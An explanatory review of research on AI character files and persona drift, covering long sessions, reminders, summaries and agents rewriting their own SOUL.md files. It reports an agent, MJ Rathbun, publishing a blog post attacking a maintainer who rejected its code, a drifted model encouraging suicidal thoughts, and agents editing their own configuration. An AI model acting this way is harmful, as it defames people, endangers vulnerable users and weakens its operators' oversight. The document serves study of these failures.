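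Brennan and Cheong reached a similar conclusion about wording while designing a tool for searching an archive of about 6,900 documents. They had planned to use characters such as a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner, but expected these two to search in almost the same way despite their different voices. They replaced the planned characters with six others, each with rules for wording a search and ranking the results. One looks for networks of collaborators and ranks work by a single author low, even when it is central to the topic. They also point out that a character can act on a disposition only if its tools provide the information it needs. Likewise, Ana's session can't check a deduction without access to her records or the tax rules.

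Ana could use both kinds of line. "Before you enter a figure that someone else supplied, look it up" specifies the action she wants when the friend's email arrives. It doesn't cover a friend who gets the filing deadline wrong, so the general line about wariness is still useful.

### Whether the change is only on the surface

A character file can change an agent's behavior as well as its wording. It has done so if it moves the agent's success rate from one end of the scale to the other, if the agent starts talking to witnesses instead of reading files, or if a model chooses the cautious option in a dilemma that its policy doesn't mention.

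The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that a description reliably changes the behaviour it names or clearly implies, as long as the model doesn't already behave that way and nothing else in the prompt has a stronger influence. Otherwise, the behaviour depends on the model and the task. This would explain why tone is so easy to change. An instruction to be dry applies to every sentence, whereas a session told to be wary must first recognise the few moments that call for it.

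Several of the null results also support the surface view less than they seem to. A description can't make a correct answer more correct, and no one has shown that it can make Claude Opus 4.7 take up more activities on an island it already explores thoroughly. To show that a file can't affect conduct, researchers would have to describe, in concrete terms, a disposition the model lacks, and then find no change in a setting where the model could act on it. The card task comes closest, since the models had room to become more cautious, but its description used general trait words that don't clearly imply turning over fewer cards.

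## How an assigned or default character changes during a long session

When Ana opens a session in the morning, the context contains the system prompt, which includes her three lines, and her first message. By evening it also contains receipts, tax tables, search results and the session's replies. Her three lines are normally still there, word for word, although *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites a bug report that Claude Code doesn't restore a custom system prompt when a user resumes a session. If the session has become less wary by evening, something in the added text probably caused the change.

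Persona drift is a change in a model's character as the context grows. A session with an assigned character can lose it and behave more like the model's default persona. A session without one can lose habits of the default persona, for example by naming a favourite programming language when a fresh session would answer that it has none. Ana has reason to worry about losing an assigned character, but the largest experiment so far measured changes in the default persona.

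### Four possible mechanisms

A language model computes each new token using an operation called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 1,000-token character file at the start of a session would receive half of it after 1,000 tokens of conversation and 1% after 99,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so researchers have to measure how much attention the file loses.

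In an influential early experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following a system prompt through a long dialogue. Their paper, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, reports that compliance fell significantly within eight rounds and that attention to the prompt fell with it. They proposed that the loss of attention caused the drift, and built split-softmax, which increases attention to the system prompt while the model runs. It gave a better trade-off between stability and performance than two alternatives. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because more attention to the prompt might help even if something else had weakened the character.

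The model may also imitate its own earlier replies, since they are part of the text it continues. If it accepts an unchecked figure early in a session, that reply remains in the context as an example of accepting unchecked figures for the rest of the session.

The model may also adapt to whoever it is talking to. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate each other on controversial topics for 20 turns. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's usual way of arguing, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. These debates were between models, so a human user's influence may be different.

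Finally, the model may return to the persona that its training made most likely. When Ko and Geiping paired each model with a copy of itself, the conversations started out alike, then each moved to a region characteristic of its model. The same pattern appeared when a neutral role replaced the roles of supporter and opponent, so the debating roles don't explain it.

Early work suggested that a character decays steadily over a session, but later results are mixed. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and cites one team that found models gradually stopped following a user's constraints and reverted to their default responses, and another that found the divergence levelled off. The proposed mechanisms also predict different results. If the opening text is diluted, any added text of the same length should do equal damage, whereas if the model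 adapts to its context, the content of the added text should matter more than its length.

### Assigned characters move towards the default

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed sarcastic and cold characters over 100 turns in three models. The sarcastic character became less adversarial, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models, and held up best in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cold character became warmer and more humanlike in all three. Both characters moved toward each model's default behavior, which random instability wouldn't produce. If Ana's file asks for a dry tone, she should probably expect the replies to grow friendlier as the session goes on.

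Leins and colleagues measured a much larger loss. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models play a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. Every four turns, four judge models read only the latest part and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any reminder, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

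Some of that fall may not be a loss of character. A student who has described being distracted in class doesn't need to describe it again, and a real student's score might also fall as the conversation moves on. Leins and colleagues had no human conversations to compare with. They left out characters with mild symptoms because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. That negligible drift fits a return to the default persona, but a character with few symptoms also has little room for its score to fall.

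The same review reports earlier experiments, by some of the same researchers, in which the persona faded from models' unscripted conversation, but the models still described themselves in line with it when asked directly. A model's behavior can therefore move further from the character it describes as a session goes on.

### Fifty-seven real coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift in real work, using 57 long sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI that 29 people had donated. The sessions ran from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and most were software projects.

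Asking an agent about itself in the middle of a task would change the rest of the session. The researchers therefore copied the context at a chosen point, gave the copy to a model, asked it one question, and then discarded the copy. The main questions included what the model's favourite programming language is and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that began by saying the model has no personal preferences scored 3, and one that simply named Python scored 0.

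As a control, the same model answered the same question after meaningless filler text that matched the real session in length and pattern of turns. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

In the broadest comparison, 23 models received copies of a single Claude Code session, taken at up to 12 places in it. The session had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as editing a file or running a command. Scores for 17 of the models fell by at least 0.30 points. The table shows some of the 23 models.

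| Model | Score after filler | Score after the coding session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Ding and colleagues call Opus 4.1 an unexplained exception among the Claude models. Its score after filler suggests that it was an exception because it already stated preferences freely and had little reticence to lose. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability because it started near the top of the scale and stayed there.

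All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written. For most of them, the test therefore measured how far they adopt another assistant's manner, not how they would drift in a session of their own.

The drift appeared early in the session rather than building up slowly. When the researchers sampled the beginning more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 and a gap of 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. The researchers usually gave the model only a window of about 30,000 characters from the session, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but the gap didn't grow in a run with the full context either.

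Compaction, in which a program replaces older context with a summary, made little difference. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03. Text from unrelated sessions, and real text in shuffled order, shifted the replies about as much as the session's own history did. If almost any real coding work causes this drift, a summary of coding work may be enough to sustain it.

### How much drift, and of what

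The size of the effect across all 57 sessions depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the tested model, the average gap was 0.165 points under the main judge and ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across judges from five model families. The combined scores of the Sonnet and GPT judges could not be distinguished from no drift. Larger gaps are more consistent across judges. For example, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 as judges found gaps of 0.90 and 0.82 from the same Claude Haiku 4.5 replies. Every judge family also ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

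The problem persists in newer models, but its size varies widely. In tests from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.01 for GPT-6.

These gaps concern the default persona. None of the models had a character file to follow, and the top score was for answering in the reserved manner of a standard assistant. OpenClaw's SOUL.md can include an instruction to have strong opinions. An agent that followed such a file and answered "Python" would be in character but would score 0. The models' willingness to express preferences and experiences changed, but their answers to questions such as "Are you a person?" hardly did.

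Adaptation to the surrounding text fits this kind of drift better than dilution does. Dilution can't explain it, because the default persona comes from training and has no opening text whose share of attention could shrink. The drift was also measured against a baseline of filler of equal length. Dilution may also affect an assigned character, but *ContextEcho* can't show how much.

Drift also affected replies to requests that weren't about the model itself. Ding and colleagues asked models for one bash command (an instruction typed at a computer's command line) with no introduction and no formatting. Late in the main session, Sonnet 4.6's replies were 13.8 times as long as they were after filler. The session had no effect when the request was for exactly one word or one exact piece of JSON (a data format). Models seem to follow an instruction better in a long session when it leaves no room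 for judgement. A line telling the model to be wary does leave room, so its effect may weaken.

The same context can be useful. Models chose the details of their next action more accurately after part of the real session than after a session on another task. The researchers attribute this to the file names, errors and code in the real session. Starting a new session would remove both the drift and this information.

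### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, whereas judges see only the wording of its replies.

They had each model play 275 roles, including an analyst, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. The model also answered the questions as its ordinary self. For every role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had really taken the role on. The Assistant Axis is the average for the ordinary self minus the average for the roles. It is a direction in the space of activations, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default persona:

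```
v = mean(default activations) - mean(role activations), scaled to length 1
position = h · v        where h is the activation during the reply
```

The researchers then had other models simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed close to the Assistant end when the user asked for help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They moved away when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, described personal distress, or asked for text in a particular author's voice. Technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept them near the default.

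The latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on the position of its previous reply, though the user's messages also reflect the conversation so far.

To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a floor, τ, for the position:

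```
h becomes  h - v · min(h · v - τ, 0)
```

If the floor is 5 and a reply's position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. If the position is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. With the floor at about the default persona's usual position, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious character, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. It also helped in a long conversation where Llama 3.3 70B had drifted into encouraging suicidal thoughts in a distressed simulated user.

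Capping keeps a model close to its default persona, so it would probably weaken many assigned characters. In Llama, for instance, sarcasm and irreverence are among the traits least like the default. Keeping Contrarian in character would require a direction computed from Contrarian's own replies and access to the model's activations, which users of commercial services don't have.

Companion apps are an especially difficult case because they combine an assigned character with the emotional conversations in which models drift furthest. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community of people with AI partners, 22% of the discussions about models reported personality drift even though the model version stayed the same. Such reports can't distinguish drift within a conversation from lost memories, unannounced changes to the service or changes in the user's expectations. Researchers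 have started to test companions directly. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on long-running real conversations, cites *Best friends, not forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026), which audited persona collapse and behavioural drift over long periods.

### Why coding looked stable in one experiment and not in the other

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps a model close to its default persona, but Ding and colleagues found that coding sessions move most models away from theirs. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this disagreement, because Ding and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 32B, one of Lu's three models, and found a gap in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.469.

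Length probably isn't the main reason either. Lu's conversations were short, but much of the drift in the main coding session appeared within 25 agent steps. The type of material may matter more. Lu's simulated users chatted about code, while the donated sessions contained commands, results and an agent at work.

The biggest difference between the studies is probably when they measured the model's behavior. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, which keep a model near its default. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question, which is closer to the kind of message that moves a model away from its default. The filler control received the same question, so the question alone can't have caused the gap, but it may have revealed a change that a request to fix a bug would have left hidden. Ana's session could likewise look unchanged through hours of routine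 entries and then behave differently when the friend's email arrives.

The two experiments also measured different things. Ding and colleagues tried to repair the drift in Qwen 3 32B by pushing its activations back along Lu's axis. The position recovered, but the judge's scores fell slightly. The researchers tried this at only one layer, so a different intervention might work. Still, a model can evidently move back towards the Assistant end of the axis without sounding more like the assistant.

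### A persona carried by earlier replies

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) tested more directly whether a model's own earlier turns sustain a persona. When a model processes a token, it stores some of the results in a key-value cache, which attention uses for every later token. The model therefore draws on its stored internal interpretation of the conversation as well as the words.

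They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which a user gradually leads the model to talk about its own experience until it claims to be conscious. They then shifted the cached activations by about 15% towards the Assistant end of Lu's axis, only for the tokens of the model's own replies and in 16 of its layers. They did not change the text of the conversation.

The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times it was asked who it was, while the edited model always called itself a language model. A judge also scored replies to twelve other questions about experience, morality and safety, on a scale from 0 (the ordinary assistant) to 9 (the conscious persona). The average score was 5.5 for the unedited model and 2.1 for the edited one.

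In another test, Beckmann and Butlin capped the activations only while the model was writing. This kept its replies near the Assistant end but hardly changed how it processed the user's messages. The persona therefore seems to lapse while the model reads and to return, through attention to its earlier replies, when it writes again.

Beckmann and Butlin call both results preliminary. They come from one model and one kind of conversation, and the user had drawn the persona out without a character file. But the edit is good evidence that a persona can be partly stored in the model's previous turns, which would make drift self-sustaining, as the imitation explanation predicts. The same effect could also help Ana, because careful replies to several doubtful claims in the morning may keep the session wary in the afternoon better than her one line could.

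### What a reminder does

If the opening text has lost influence, repeating it might restore that influence. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens between the coding session and the question. In it, they told the model that it was an AI assistant with no memory between sessions and no opinions about the user. The exchange also included the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences" and an example of a bash command with no introduction.

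Scores returned almost to the maximum for nearly every model tested. To find out whether the content of the exchange mattered, the researchers replaced it with exchanges of the same form that didn't mention identity, and tested these on Claude Sonnet 5.

| Text inserted after the session | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Writing note headings | 1.90 |
| Converting units | 2.00 |
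| Writing numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder with its demonstration | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instruction alone, before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges recovered a quarter to a half as much as the reminder did, so part of the reminder's effect is a general reset that any short, orderly exchange can produce. On strict output formats that the reminder didn't demonstrate, this reset seems to account for the whole improvement. Models complied 82.1% of the time without an insertion, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with the unit conversions.

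The reminder's advantage on the personal questions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences can repeat this when asked about beautiful code.

On four Claude models, the reminder worked better in a recent user message than in the system prompt, where a character file normally goes. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.00 with the reminder in a user message and 2.57 with it in the system prompt. Scores were still close to the maximum about 100 messages after a single insertion, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded.

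Leins and colleagues compared reminders for an assigned character, the student with ADHD, varying both their content and their timing. On the fixed schedule, the model received a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, it received one whenever the judges' total had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value at turn 4. The percentages measure how much each method slowed the decline once reminders could take effect.

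| What the model received | Timing | Total at first rating | Total at last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling it to remember its persona | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences telling it to remember its persona | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| The full description again | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| The full description again | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
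| New instructions about the behaviours that had changed | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before reminding the model had no clear advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. The adaptive conditions with fixed wording also typically used more reminders, four or five compared with three on the schedule. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than pointing back to it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed moderate and severe symptoms separately.

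The tailored instructions did best by far. A separate model read the latest messages and a list of which symptoms had become weaker or stronger since the start, then wrote two to four sentences of instructions for the student's next reply. The test favored this method because the list came from the same 18-item ratings that the researchers used to measure success. An author who wants to preserve wariness has no such scale, and would first need a way to notice that the session has stopped checking things.

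Every reminder in this experiment disappeared from the context after one reply, which may be why the effects were so brief. With the full description on a fixed schedule, the total rose by an average of 0.82 points over the intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.19 over the others (which include the steep early decline before any reminder). Ding and colleagues' reminder stayed in the context and kept working. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the difference, but leaving a correction in the conversation takes little effort. If Ana sees the session enter an unchecked figure, she could name that figure and ask for the check. The correction would then stay in the context, along with the session's more careful reply.

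## Reloading, summarising and rewriting the file between sessions

Ana closes the session in the evening, and a new one starts the next morning. What the new session receives of the old one's character depends on whether it loads the same three lines word for word, a summary of the previous day, or a file that the old session changed before it ended.

A word-for-word reload preserves the file, but not any extra wariness the old session gained by catching two wrong figures. A summary can pass that experience on, but the model that writes it decides what to keep, and the next session can't see what was left out. An edited file can look complete when it isn't. If the last line now reads "You are wary of suspicious claims", nothing in it shows that it once covered every unchecked claim, including plausible ones.

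Agents often use several of these routes at once. Wilson and colleagues' Moltbook agents each kept one session going across hundreds of scheduled activations. The program supplied their character files and compacted the conversation whenever the context filled up. The researchers logged each compaction because it might cause a break in behaviour unrelated to the files they were testing.

### The agent that spoke of Paul as someone else

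Reloading a file can go wrong, even though the program only has to copy text into a prompt. This happened in February 2026 to an agent called Paul, and David Fraile Navarro explains why in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*. Paul ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customised version of OpenClaw, and its user talked to it through the chat service Discord. At intervals the program also sent Paul a heartbeat, an automatic message telling it to check whether anything needed doing. If nothing did, Paul replied with a fixed acknowledgement.

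After a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent referred to Paul in the third person and claimed it had no direct access to Discord. The user pointed out that they were reading its messages on Discord, and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

Fraile Navarro first suspected that the long run of automatic exchanges had crowded out the character, but his tests contradicted this. He rebuilt the conversation using the same model, with Paul's character text in the system prompt, and none of the 46 trials went wrong, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

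The fault was in the program, which supplied the character text with the command that started a session but not with the commands that resumed one. In a two-turn test, the system prompt had 44,654 characters on the first turn and 27,478 on the second. The missing 17,176 characters contained the persona and the heartbeat instructions. The conversation history was intact, so from the second turn on the model could still read everything Paul had written, but it no longer had an instruction to be Paul.

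This made it easy to test what happens when the character text disappears but the memory of the character stays. Fraile Navarro supplied the text on every turn in 20 sessions and only on the first turn in 40. Each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then the original greeting. He counted a session as a failure if the agent sent the human a heartbeat acknowledgement, didn't recognise that the user was talking to it on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else.

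None of the 20 sessions with the text failed, while 37 of the 40 without it did, and 31 of those treated Paul as someone else. One heartbeat was enough to make all ten sessions fail, and more heartbeats only changed the form of the failure. After one, half the sessions answered the greeting with the bare acknowledgement. After fifteen, none did, and the agents instead explained why the message wasn't for them.

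The character sometimes persisted after the text was lost. In another 20 sessions, a human exchange full of details about Paul replaced the heartbeats, and no agent treated Paul as someone else on the next turn. The earlier replies apparently sustained the persona for a while, much as Beckmann and Butlin found with their "ghost in the machine". But the human exchange differed from a heartbeat in both its source and how much it said about Paul, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

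All ten sessions that received the restored text along with the greeting immediately answered as Paul. In five other conversations, Fraile Navarro removed the text and restored it on the next turn, and each time the agent went straight from talking about Paul to talking as Paul.

The user's objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions, far less often than the original incident suggested. One agent interpreted the objection as part of a conversation between the user and Paul that did not concern it.

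Even the apparent recoveries were doubtful. Fraile Navarro asked recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the character text throughout. The other 17 recovered agents spoke as Claude, and four of them described Paul as a role or the name of a bot. In a separate test with a greeting that didn't mention Paul, ten agents without the text all seemed normal, but all ten identified as Claude when asked directly.

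The count of 1 against 17 comes from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed about mixed answers, such as one that named Paul with Opus 4.5 "under the hood". Under the scheme he had fixed in advance, the result was 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The second figure ranged from 6 to 17 of 17 across the three models he used as coders, but each model's coding showed a clear difference between the groups.

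A user could easily have missed the failure, because the software that delivered the agent's messages stripped out heartbeat acknowledgements. Of the 37 failed replies, 9 would never have arrived and 19 others would have arrived without the clearest sign of the fault. OpenClaw's contributors independently reported the same problem three months after the incident. They fixed it by making the program supply the character text on every turn, although the old behaviour remains as an optional mode.

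These results come from one model in one deployment, and Fraile Navarro sent the heartbeats in quick succession rather than over days. His question also tested what the agent called itself, not how it behaved, and a session that answers as Claude may still look up the friend's deduction. A failure would be harder to spot in Ana's case than in Paul's because her file doesn't give the agent a name. If the program stopped supplying the file, the only sign would be a missed check. Reading the prompt that the program sends would be a better test than asking the session who it is.

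### What a chain of summaries loses

Anything that Ana and the old session never put in a file can reach the new one only through a summary. If the new session then summarises its own day, starting from the summary it received, the old material goes through another rewrite. Here is an invented example of three evenings' notes:

```
Mon: The home-office deduction probably doesn't apply, because Ana
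     rents a desk elsewhere. Ask the accountant before changing anything.
Tue: Home-office deduction doesn't apply. Accountant to confirm.
Wed: No home-office deduction.
```

Each note is a fair summary of the one before it, but Tuesday's leaves out "probably" and the reason, and Wednesday's also leaves out the instruction to ask the accountant. If Ana gives up the rented desk in June, a session that has only Wednesday's note has no indication that the answer may have changed.

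Traits are probably even easier to lose than hedges, because a summary of a working day records what happened rather than how wary the session was. A writer short of space would keep the deduction and drop the remark that the session had double-checked everything the friend sent.

Such losses could add up over many rewrites. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each line survives a rewrite with probability 0.9, independently of earlier rewrites and of the other lines. A line's chance of surviving ten rewrites is then about 0.35 (0.9^10), and the chance that all three lines of Ana's file survive is about 0.04 (0.35^3). If the probability per rewrite were 0.99, a single line's chance of surviving ten rewrites would be about 0.90.

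Real losses are unlikely to be so even. If half the lines in a long file always survive and the other half each have a 0.8 probability of surviving each rewrite, the first rewrite still preserves 90% of the lines on average. Ten rewrites preserve 55%, compared with 35% if every line had the same 90% chance each time. The lines that survive would probably be facts used every day, since any session missing one would soon have to find it out again, whereas an exception or a reason may not come up for months.

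Researchers have argued this point more than they have measured it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a 2026 survey of risks, identifies the loss of instructions during compression as a common cause of agents departing from what their users wanted. It cites earlier work in which lost constraints led to severe failures in OpenClaw. It also describes how a small deviation can grow once later steps treat it as settled, as happens to Monday's guess in Wednesday's note. The survey gives good reason to think that summaries sometimes drop constraints, but it doesn't measure how often.

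Babu and colleagues had models restate an assigned policy as a self-description, and the restatement kept about 93% of the policy's effect on receivers. That is encouraging for a single rewrite, but if every further rewrite lost the same share, about half the effect would remain after ten. They tested only one rewrite, and it was easy because the policy was short and appeared in full in the author's prompt. A summary of a month with Ana would have to compress far more, and nobody would have marked which parts showed the character.

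An author can avoid most of this by keeping the character's description out of the summaries. If each session loads the original line about wariness and rewrites only the day's events, losses can't accumulate in that line. A session can also work from the original records of the events, when they still exist, instead of from yesterday's summary.

### When the agent edits its own file

Some of what the old session learned about itself belongs in the character file, and in OpenClaw the agent is allowed to add it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, compares this with a person who announces that they will be more decisive and then carries on as before. When an agent writes "be decisive" in a file that every later session loads, the announcement also becomes an instruction that takes effect at the next start.

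Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied what models write when they can revise their own system prompts. Six models each began with an empty prompt. A model drafted a new version, tried it out in test conversations, and either saved it or declared that it had finished. When it saved a version, it also wrote a message to its successor explaining the change. In some runs the model had no goal, in others it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to make itself better, whatever it took that to mean. Each model completed three runs under each of these conditions, for a total of 54.

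The models differed most in whether they stopped rewriting. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run. Opus usually did so within three rewrites, arguing that changing more without evidence of a problem would be dishonest. GPT-4o declared itself finished in 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and the model kept adding material such as frameworks for calming people in a crisis. Grok-4 stopped when the task let it describe who it was, but not when the task was to improve. A good line has fewer chances to disappear if the agent stops after two or three versions than if it always finds something to add.

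Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted even through the run of 101 versions, although the wording around them kept changing. They may have persisted because the same model wrote every version in a run. If GPT-4o tends to describe itself as honest, the word will come back whether or not it was in the previous draft. The runs also started with no assigned traits, so Ana can't learn from them whether an agent would preserve a degree of wariness that isn't typical of its model.

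Stroganov tracked values mainly by searching the prompts for families of related words, and stresses that this measures what the prompts contain, not what the models do. The method can also miss changes in meaning. If a prompt first told the model to be honest even when the answer is unwelcome, and later told it to be honest and encouraging, the method would still count honesty as preserved.

Such changes are easier to find if the original text is still there to compare. *MicroVerse* (2026) keeps it in a simulation where 25 agents live on a grid and need access to water to survive. Each agent has an initial profile that never changes and a second profile that it may revise when it reflects on its memories. The program records the second profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has chosen to write something. In pilot runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles,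 27 of them about self-deception. Self-deception has little obvious connection to the need for water, so these additions may reflect what language models tend to write about themselves more than anything that happened on the grid. *MicroVerse* treats the added boundaries only as changes in the text, not in the agents' conduct.

How readily an agent rewrites its character seems to depend on the model and on the file it starts with. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) followed OpenClaw agents as they read posts on Moltbook. Less capable models left their character file, SOUL.md, alone. More capable models rewrote it in response to what they read, and MiniMax-M2.1 did so especially often. Rewriting was much rarer when the starting file strongly emphasised safety, while files with a low and a medium emphasis gave similar results.

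Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Moltbook which found that agents' behaviour depended mostly on SOUL.md and hardly at all on how other agents reacted to them. If so, other agents should have difficulty changing an agent whose file is locked. If the agent can edit the file, the posts it reads could have a lasting effect on it through those edits.

### The SOUL.md of MJ Rathbun

The best-known case of a possibly self-edited character is an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. In February 2026, it proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), in a note of 12 February, reports that Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal and that the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent later published an apology.

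The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh published the operator's account and the agent's character file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and the operator rotated between models from several companies. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared.

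The file is short and contains no instruction to harm anyone. It opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and to champion free speech. It also forbids obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, under the heading of its only real rule. If the agent was using this file when it wrote about Shambaugh, it followed the line about not standing down but not the rule against being obnoxious. Nobody ran the same agent with the default SOUL.md, so we don't know whether it would have responded to the rejection more calmly.

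No edit history is public, so we can't confirm that the agent gradually edited itself into a bully. Some details fit that account. The file includes OpenClaw's standard invitation to update it, the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on, and several lines read like a model's prose. The operator couldn't say when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file or changed. But the file also included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any change.

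Other details suggest a human author. The opening has "Your" for "You're", and the free-speech line misspells "amendment", which a language model would be unlikely to do. The line about not standing down has no spelling mistakes, but in the published copy it is the only one with curly apostrophes. Shambaugh noticed the same curly apostrophes in the operator's statement and plain ones in the agent's posts. This is only weak evidence that the agent didn't write that line, one of the two that matter most, into the file itself, since text pasted from a word processor can also have curly apostrophes.

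Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He didn't divide the 75% between a file that the operator wrote and one that the agent edited. His best guess was that the operator supplied several lines and the agent changed or added others. The agent wrote "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me" in a post about its configuration, which leaves the question open.

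Wilson and colleagues cite the MJ Rathbun case as a documented example of personality drift through self-editing, and for that reason they denied all thirteen of their agents write access to SOUL.md. The precaution was sensible for an experiment that compares character files, but their description of the case is more definite than Shambaugh's own account.

### Edit histories, locked files and the agent's own corrections

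An edit history would have settled most of the argument about MJ Rathbun. Version control software such as Git stores every saved version of a file with its date and author, so a user can see which lines the agent added and restore an earlier version.

Researchers already keep records like this for OpenClaw agents. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could change their own configuration, and Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* displays every edit they made to their text files across all sessions. It also shows how much there is to review. On one day in February, an agent called Ash went through 4,838 turns and used its tools 2,489 times. Three days later, it ran 48 sessions. A complete history of such an agent is useful after something goes wrong, but few users would read it every day.

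Restoring an old version of the file may not bring back the old behaviour. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original character file asked for careful reasoning that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version asked for short, decisive answers with few caveats. During a training phase with the edited file, users repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence, and the agent could store these interactions in its memory. Tallam then restored the original file but left the memory in place. GPT-4.1 judged the agent's answers to five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

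| Character file | Memory from training | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with the current file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | No | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the file lowered it only to 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5.0-point increase (68%) remained. Tallam calls this hysteresis, a term from physics for an effect that persists after its cause has gone.

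The experiment doesn't show that the edit caused the decisiveness that remained. It lacks a condition in which the agent kept the original file throughout and met the same impatient users. The agent might have become just as decisive without any edit, because it remembered that its users wanted quick answers. The test is also small, with one pair of related models and five tasks. Even so, someone who restores SOUL.md but not MEMORY.md has restored only part of what the next session reads.

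Tallam also proposes a rough score for how difficult each part of an agent is to supervise:

```
score = (rate of change × influence × (1 - reversibility)) / (visibility + 0.05)
```

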